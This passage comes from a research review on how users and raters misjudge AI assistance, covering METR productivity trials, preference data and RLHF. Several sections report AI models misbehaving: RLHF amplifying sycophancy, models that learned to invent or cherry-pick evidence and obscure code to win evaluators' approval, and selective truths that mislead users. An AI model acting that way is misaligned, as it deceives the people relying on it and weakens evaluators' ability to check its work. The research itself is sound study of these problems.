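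Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

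Earlier workplace experiments counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. METR's developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so splitting one task into three while using AI could not improve the result.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Everyone had expected AI to save time, and afterwards the developers still thought it had.

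| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The experts were further off, although they had a detailed description of the study and METR offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

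The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, which may be why the developers did not notice their mistake even after many hours with the tools.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study was small. In a later update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the extra time. But even if AI added only 2%, the developers' belief that it had saved them 20% was wrong by 22 percentage points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's help than that AI slowed them down much.

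### Possible explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings of 74 tasks to measure how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They also spent somewhat more of their time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Several said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years on the project.

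The developers were free to ignore the AI, so the slowdown is itself a sign that they misjudged when it would help. A developer who knew when AI would help could have used it only then, and would have been no slower overall. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors and list over-optimism among the five that probably contributed to the slowdown.

Developers may also have used AI too much because they were in an experiment about it. Some said they had, but they slowed down about as much as those who reported using it normally. Others said that AI made the work less tiring. The trial did not establish whether they knowingly accepted a longer task in exchange for an easier one or thought the work took less time because it felt easier.

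Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, which critics can also raise as an objection. But the developers who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These comparisons are weak evidence because they divide a group of only 16.

AI may have led the developers to do more than they had planned. When they could use it, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the extra code was valuable, the time figures would understate AI's contribution. But developers who reported doing more than planned slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra work had caused the delay.

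The slowdown applies to tools from February to June 2025 and to experts working on code they knew very well. Earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%. Becker and colleagues think AI could have sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, though it usually left out documentation and tests. Anyone who inferred from the slowdown that the model could not program would have underrated it.

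### Developers who would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, and some no longer wanted to work without them.

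More developers than before declined to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate was right, AI would have saved 90% of the time on each of those tasks, but the experiment recorded none of them. Another developer completed none of the tasks he or she was randomly assigned to do without AI.

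Besides enthusiasm for AI, lower pay was also a problem. METR had cut the rate to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

The raw estimates of how AI changed the time taken were −18% for the original developers, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Negative numbers mean that developers were faster with AI, as the scale is the same as for the earlier +19%. METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which has caused confusion because a negative speedup would normally mean a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the original group's result as "essentially unchanged", which would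 be roughly true only if −18% meant a slowdown like the earlier 19%.

Other readers made the opposite mistake of claiming that METR had demonstrated an 18% boost, which the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against. Both intervals include zero, so the raw data are compatible with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% speedup for the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on context.

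METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the new estimates are probably too low. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's reasoning assumes developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. They could do this and still overestimate the average saving, as the first group did. Their reluctance to give up AI does not by itself show that it saves them much time, since developers also expected a large saving when the tools were slowing them down.

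### Later estimates from METR

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a day, even though the display adds little to the project. AI sped up that task but did not save the researcher a day, because the researcher would not have built the display without it.

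Looking back to March 2025, survey respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. Developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which corresponds to working 1.25 times as fast, so the two groups had similar impressions. The survey did not time its respondents, and they did different kinds of work from the developers, so their impression may have been more accurate.

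METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the first trial and adjusted their estimates, perhaps too far. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the value they were adding.

Developers can also judge their own time savings correctly but misjudge the team's, for example when they finish early and leave the checking to a colleague. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, while code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

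METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

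Estimating AI's contribution to a whole company's progress is harder still. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company working without AI, and part of the evidence came from employee surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot check the 80% figure.

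### Seconds saved on simple tasks

People also overestimate AI's help with very easy tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants in total. They used 24 tasks that people could each do unaided in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a short thank-you message.

In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and another 1,001 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

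| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take them alone, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they had predicted. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had allowed for the whole task. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower. The 7.5-second saving across all tasks was not statistically significant.

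The illusion was much weaker for human help. People predicted that help from a highly intelligent person would save about 11 seconds.

They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, but for a different reason. They correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated how much they would take without it. On a seven-point scale, they predicted a reduction of 0.90, and the measured reduction was 0.62. AI did make the tasks feel easier, which may help explain why people keep using it when it saves no time.

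The participants assigned to use AI had to send at least one prompt, even if they already knew the answer, so someone who could choose when to use it might save more time. But participants in the first study could choose, and those who used AI were not significantly faster than those who did not. Participants used AI for 47% of the tasks, more than the 33% that a separate group had predicted.

These results concern trivial tasks and a chat window that people had to type or paste into, and provide no evidence about work that takes hours. Yu and colleagues also removed wrong and poor answers before comparing times, so the comparison does not show whether AI improved the answers. They removed 4.7% of the answers people gave alone and 2.3% of those they gave with AI.

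### Scores on a law school test

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied correct answers instead of time in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them. They had to send it at least one prompt per question.

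The researchers also ran the model alone 100 times and took unaided scores from an earlier study of 3,543 people. After answering the questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with ChatGPT, how many they would have got right without it, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

| Number correct out of 20 | Measured average | Participants' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
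| Person alone | 9.45 (earlier study) | 11.61 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 17.74 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |

Participants using ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points above the unaided average and overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points. The paper's abstract rounds these figures to three and four. The average participant still did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, so there was uplift but no synergy. Fernandes and colleagues judged that 145 of the 246 participants had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

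The participants in this study overrated ChatGPT more than they overrated themselves, though people often cite the study as evidence that AI makes users overrate themselves. They overestimated ChatGPT's solo score by four questions and thought it would have done better without them. Their estimate of that score rose from 16.54 before the test to 17.74 after it. In this case, working with the model inflated their judgment of its capability, and they never saw the answer key, which could have corrected that judgment.

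The second study included a group that worked without AI and offered all participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. The 245 participants with ChatGPT scored 13.31 on average and estimated 17.13, while the 207 without it scored 9.71 and estimated 13.62. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so ChatGPT improved their answers but barely changed the accuracy of their self-assessment on average.

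The pattern of who made the largest errors seemed to change. Low scorers usually overestimate their results most, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled each person's estimate as depending on (θ + *b*)/σ, where θ is the person's skill, *b* is a general tendency to guess too high and σ is noise in judging one's own skill. If σ is 1, estimates rise with skill as fast as actual scores do. A larger σ makes estimates vary less between people than scores do, so the weakest people overestimate most.

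Between the earlier unaided sample and the first group with ChatGPT, σ fell from 1.78 to 1.01 and *b* rose from 0.23 to 0.45. The model therefore suggests that participants with ChatGPT shared a stronger general tendency to guess high, and that the extra error linked to low skill disappeared.

In the raw scores, the lowest-scoring participants in that group still overestimated by about 4.5 points, and the highest-scoring by 1.7. Under the model, this difference comes from the general tendency to guess high, which has less room to show among people already close to 20. ChatGPT also brought many scores close to 14, so participants' scores differed less. It is safer to say that the usual link between low skill and overestimation weakened than that it vanished.

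Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at estimating their own scores, though the correlation was only 0.21.

### Too much trust and too little

People who wrongly believe a tool saved them time are likely to use it again. In their third study, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy ones. Those who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Participants made this choice immediately after the first two tasks, so some may simply have kept working the same way.

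People can trust that a tool is worth using while doubting its output. The developers in METR's study, for example, believed that AI was saving them time even though they rejected most of its suggestions.

If people credited themselves with the AI's answers, they would overestimate what they could do without it. The LSAT participants overestimated their unaided ability, but using ChatGPT did not make this worse. Before the test, they guessed that they would get 11.64 questions right alone, and after it they guessed 11.61. In the second study, participants who worked alone estimated their own scores two points higher than that.

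*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) nevertheless argues that people raise their opinion of themselves to match the quality of what they produce with AI. The LSAT estimates do not support this, but other studies it reviews fit the claim better. In one, people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the system was removed. Some writers also took credit for a chatbot's work by later claiming its ideas as their own.

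Koch also describes a field experiment with 994 students. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than others in practice sessions, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A student who made the same mistake, taking the practice results as a measure of their own ability, would have been badly prepared for the exam.

Overestimating one's own performance can also lead to too little trust in AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people who overestimated themselves rejected helpful advice from an AI. A tutorial improved their self-assessment but may also have led some to believe they were better than the AI. The participants' overconfidence may not have come from earlier work with AI, so the study only suggests what people who take credit for a model's answers might do next.

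People who overrate the answers they reach with AI have little reason to check them. The LSAT participants were almost as confident when they were wrong (77 out of 100 on average) as when they were right (82). Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. Showing users more of the model's reasoning may not help. In *Explaining Too Much*, 559 people answered similar questions, and those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the model more but scored no higher than those who saw only its answers.

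## Chat assistant ratings: what preference data measures

A programmer's mistaken estimate of time saved mainly affects that programmer, but ratings of chat assistants have much wider effects because they are used in training and public leaderboards. A user who supplies a clever idea, gets it back in polished form and clicks the thumbs-up has given the model credit for the idea. The harm depends partly on whether the user was rating one reply or choosing between two.

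### From votes to scores

In a typical comparison, a person writes a prompt, reads two replies and picks the better one. Developers call a collection of such choices preference data. They usually assume that each reply has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people pick one reply over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *r*(*x*, *a*) is the reward of reply *a*, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

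Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula's predictions fit the recorded choices. They then train the chat assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A leaderboard scores each model instead of each reply. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means winning ten votes for every one lost. This is the same formula in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

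### When the user's contribution cancels

Suppose the analyst with the bus report sends the same notes to two models and gets drafts with rewards of 1.2 and 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the analyst has a 60% chance of preferring the first. Now suppose the analyst also credits the drafts with the insight in the notes, which adds an undeserved amount *u*(*x*) = 2 to each. The gap is (1.2 + 2) − (0.8 + 2), which is still 0.4, so the chance is still 60%.

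When raters compare replies to the same prompt, the user's contribution cancels, however large it is. A reward model trained on these votes cannot learn that contribution, because adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

Star ratings, thumbs-up rates and satisfaction surveys lack this protection. If the analyst gives each draft a score out of ten, both scores go up. A model whose users write excellent notes could also outscore an equally good model whose users write poor ones. Misplaced credit can therefore make assistants in general look more capable than they are without changing their order in blind comparisons.

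The undeserved credit cancels out only if both replies get the same amount, which may stop being true after the first turn of a conversation. One model might ask whether the passenger figures include school holidays, and the analyst's answer might improve the next draft. If the other model doesn't ask, the analyst will have contributed more to the first model's conversation. The first model would deserve some of the extra credit, since drawing out useful information is a real ability, but the information itself came from the analyst.

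Undeserved credit can also differ between replies when only one repeats the user's idea, or when the rater knows or guesses which model wrote each reply and expects more from one model. In all these cases, the probability that the rater prefers reply *a* becomes σ(*r*_a − *r*_b + *u*_a − *u*_b), where *u*_a and *u*_b are the amounts of undeserved credit.

Suppose two replies are equally good but such a bias leads people to choose the first 57% of the time. The difference between *u*_a and *u*_b is then ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. In Elo terms this is 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43), or about 49 points, which could easily change the order of closely matched models. If the bias affected only one vote in five, the first model would win 51.4% of votes and lead by about 10 points.

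Votes on work that a user and a model produce together can accurately reflect its quality and still be weak evidence of the model's solo ability. A user may improve one model's results more than another's, as in Riedl and Weidmann's multiple-choice study, so the model alone may not deserve credit for the better result.

### Getting one's own idea back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. It can lead users to credit the model for their own opinions. A user supplies an opinion, the model restates it with better arguments, and the user takes the restatement as evidence of the model's good judgment. When a user compares two replies to the same prompt, the user's contribution cancels out if both replies restate the opinion, but not if one of them disagrees.

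Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when such agreement is positively correlated with e^(β*r*) among the original model's replies.

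With the hypothetical 57% bias, sycophancy can grow quickly. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees half the time, and agreeing replies earn 0.28 more reward than the others. After training, the model agrees 57% of the time if β is 1, 80% if it is 5, and 94% if it is 10. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach 4% at a β of 5. The danger is therefore greatest where the original model's answers vary. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often earned higher rewards and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

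People seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported the narrator or did not. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

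These results do not show that participants were crediting the model with their own ideas, because they may simply have enjoyed the support or thought that a reply agreeing with them must be correct. If misplaced credit were the main cause, the effect should have been larger when people supplied the story and opinions themselves, but it was about 9% either way. That comparison is only suggestive, because participants who read about somebody else's conflict had to imagine being the narrator.

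Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views, as described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). This kind of bias does not cancel out, but the analysis measured only how often people preferred agreement and did not identify their reasons.

### Expecting a better model

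Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how a model's reputation affects what people think of it after using it. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Participants first read a page with the model's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for 54 people, described a better model from the same company for another 54, and a worse one for the rest.

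Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale. GPT-5 graded the finished work.

At the start, people whose description oversold the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 5.33 for those with an accurate description and 4.79 for those whose description undersold it. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The remaining gap is striking because the people with inflated descriptions were mostly using weaker models. Nobody could oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the people with an inflated description were using the weakest model in its family, while two thirds of those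 with an unflattering one were using the strongest.

Better models produced better finished work, and how the model was described had no significant effect on the quality of the work. Impressions of the model changed for other reasons.

| Possible predictor | Change in usefulness and ease rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
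| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The numbers are standardised, so 0.47 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor raised their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more. Neither figure for quality is statistically significant. "Confidence" here means how capable people felt of doing the task with the model.

The sample is too small to show that quality had no influence. By a rough calculation, the 0.11 correlation is compatible with values from −0.05 to 0.26. The grades were also noisy, which hides real relationships. They correlated with human graders' marks at only 0.30, about as well as the human graders agreed with one another, but the grades still distinguished strong models from weak ones. Only nine people used each combination of true and described model, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier.

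Morabito and colleagues measured expectations rather than credit, since they never asked who participants thought had done the work. Low expectations do seem to have led people to do more of the work themselves. In the task with the initials, people who expected a weak model submitted phrases less similar to the model's wording than people who expected a strong one did (0.17 compared with 0.32, on a scale where 1 is identical).

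### Does hiding the name help?

The paper concludes that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". This goes well beyond the evidence for leaderboards. Voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena usually compare two anonymous replies and learn the models' names only after voting, so they have no reason to expect more from either reply. Morabito's participants saw a name first and used only one model. The conclusion applies much better to satisfaction surveys, ratings inside a named product and comparisons that show the models' names.

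Author labels can affect which of two texts people choose. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between literary passages by humans and by AI picked the AI passages less often when the passages were accurately labeled than when they were unlabeled.

But hiding a name only works if the text does not give the author away. Morabito and colleagues call the value of blind voting an open question for this reason. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges, which are models that grade AI answers, ranked medical answers from their own model about 1.24 places too high when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to style or formatting.

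By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, on items with few stylistic clues, the judges showed no significant preference for their own selections when the labels were hidden, but labels changed their scores for identical items. Regular leaderboard voters may also learn to recognise a model's style, but these studies of AI judges can't show how often that happens.

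### Approval without correctness

Blind voting does not protect against replies that are wrong but convincing. A much-cited experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training on human feedback makes such replies more common. The researchers used small models with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

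One version of the question-answering model's training used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar answers, and the other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks that human evaluators tended to run. Afterwards, 35 people judged answers about the stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an answer or program came from before or after the training.

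| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. They also found that the programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

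Later work has seriously weakened this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, presented in 2026) reports that the study's code cut the stories off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the full stories averaged about 5,000. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it, and the chat model had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

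Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that some problems in the programming task were truncated, but only about a third.

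In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team replied that many companies also truncate text during training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human evaluators who have no time to read it. The second point is partly right, since three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. But a rater who has read part of a story can still catch some errors, while this reward model could catch none. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when nothing in the training process can check the answers, and it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

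Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and other work supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made bad purchasing decisions after consulting an AI assistant. After RLHF, the assistant's selective use of true statements harmed those decisions more than before, although its vague wording harmed them less.

In both studies, people credited the model with being right or honest when it was not. This is a different error from crediting it with their own contribution. Wen's evaluators had contributed nothing to the answers they judged.

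### Choices that people do not recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies. After one comparison in five, they were shown the reply they had rejected, told they had chosen it and asked why. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of the link between Lucifer and the morning star, but after the swap praised the accuracy of the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

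The result shows that people's explanations can be poor evidence of why they chose a reply, and it suggests that many of the preferences were weak. A rater who cannot recognise which reply they chose a moment ago is unlikely to give a reliable account of whose idea made it good. The result does not mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap and annotation companies do not normally make such swaps.

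Wu also deliberately reversed some of the choices in a standard dataset, then trained reward models on it. Reversing a tenth of the choices lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To halve the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected replies, Wu had to reverse 16% of the choices for a smaller reward model and 33% for a larger one. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of information. Reversing choices between closely matched replies did far more damage than reversing easy ones.

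Random voting mistakes narrow a model's lead but don't change the ranking. If a model deserves to win 70% of its comparisons and a tenth of the votes are reversed at random, it wins 66%, and its lead shrinks from 147 to 115 Elo points. Mistakes that favour one kind of reply are worse because collecting more votes does not average them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about raters under strain, who may come to prefer emotionally validating replies, but it is a hypothesis they have no data for yet. Misplaced credit would persist in the same way if some models received more of it than others.

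Some recorded choices may not express a preference at all, which is a measurement problem regardless of who deserves credit for the reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

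### Users and onlookers

Comparing users' ratings with onlookers' ratings, or with measured results, comes closer to measuring misattributed credit. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) made both comparisons in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, using a framework called HALIE. The four models they tested predate ChatGPT, so the scores are of historical interest, but few studies since have compared so many kinds of judgment.

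In one task, 350 people solved crosswords with help from a model. They then rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Helpfulness rating | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

People using TextBabbage rated it slightly above Jumbo and Davinci but got the fewest letters right. Users rated TextDavinci much more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but they were significantly more accurate with it on only one and did worse with it on another. Lee and colleagues suggest that TextDavinci and TextBabbage gave fluent, confident answers that sounded helpful even when they were wrong. The study shows that ratings and results diverged, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much any model contributed.

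Outside raters do not necessarily judge a model better than its users do. When people edited summaries of news stories, they found TextDavinci's drafts the most helpful and changed them least. Outside raters considered TextBabbage's drafts more faithful to the stories, with 89% free of unsupported claims compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had copied long passages from the originals, which kept its drafts accurate but did not make them easy to edit. Users were judging helpfulness and raters were judging faithfulness, so they may both have been right. In a metaphor-writing task, users were most satisfied with TextDavinci, while outside raters rated sentences written with Davinci highest, but these differences were not statistically significant.

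In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had users and onlookers rate the same conversations. Each user chatted with one of four older chatbots while acting out an emotional situation, and onlookers later read the transcripts. For individual conversations, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32, and the onlookers barely agreed with each other. The onlookers could reliably tell only one chatbot apart from the rest, whereas users made finer distinctions. GPT-4's ratings matched the users' more closely than the human onlookers' did, with a correlation of 0.58.

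Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that developers should prefer users' ratings. That is sensible for measuring users' experience, but agreement with users is the wrong standard for finding users' own mistakes. If users credited the chatbots with their own contributions, they should have rated them higher overall than the onlookers did. The study compares rankings and correlations, which do not test this.

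The clearest comparison with a measured contribution comes from programming. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short tasks, either alone or with one of seven models. Because some worked alone, the researchers could estimate the difference each model made. Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those using Meta's CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, while those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a direct comparison of the two models' chat versions, programmers with the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than those with the smaller one, a statistically significant difference.

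The programmers nevertheless seemed to like the larger model less. When the models suggested code as they typed, the programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the models' helpfulness at 3.3 and 4.2 out of 10, respectively. Some complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. In the chat version, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller model. These problems were real, but they led the programmers to give too little credit to the model that apparently saved more time. METR's developers also misjudged how much AI had helped them, believing it had saved them time when it had not.

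Programmers' later behavior was more informative. They were more likely to keep accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b in their code than those from CodeLlama-7b. A company could record retention as easily as acceptance, without anyone having to judge who contributed what.

### Measuring misplaced credit directly

The programming study is the best evidence here that users misjudge a model's contribution, and the crossword study also supports this. Both compared ratings of a model's help against actual results. But the ratings were of a single model, and misplaced credit was always expected to affect ratings of that kind. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much undeserved credit affects choices between two replies. Preference datasets typically record the prompt, the replies and the choice, but not whose idea the rater thought made the chosen reply good.

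Researchers could measure this with an experiment. They would start with conversations in which the user had supplied a useful idea, then prepare two replies that independent judges considered equally good, one building on the user's idea and the other on the assistant's. The user and a stranger would each read the conversation and choose a reply. If users chose the reply with their own idea 57% of the time and strangers chose it 50%, the difference would correspond to the 49 Elo points in the earlier example. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 800 independent votes from each group, far fewer than a public leaderboard collects.

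Even then, users might choose their own idea because it suited their needs or because they liked seeing it again. The researchers would therefore also have to ask both groups to estimate how good the model's reply would have been without the idea, then check those estimates by removing the idea from the prompt and running it again.

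## Medical advice: a model's score alone and its users' score with it

User ratings are a poor guide to what a model can do alone, so developers and buyers also rely on tests of the model without users. A score from such a test can be an accurate measure of the model but a poor predictor of how well people will do when they use it. Medical advice is the best-documented case.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

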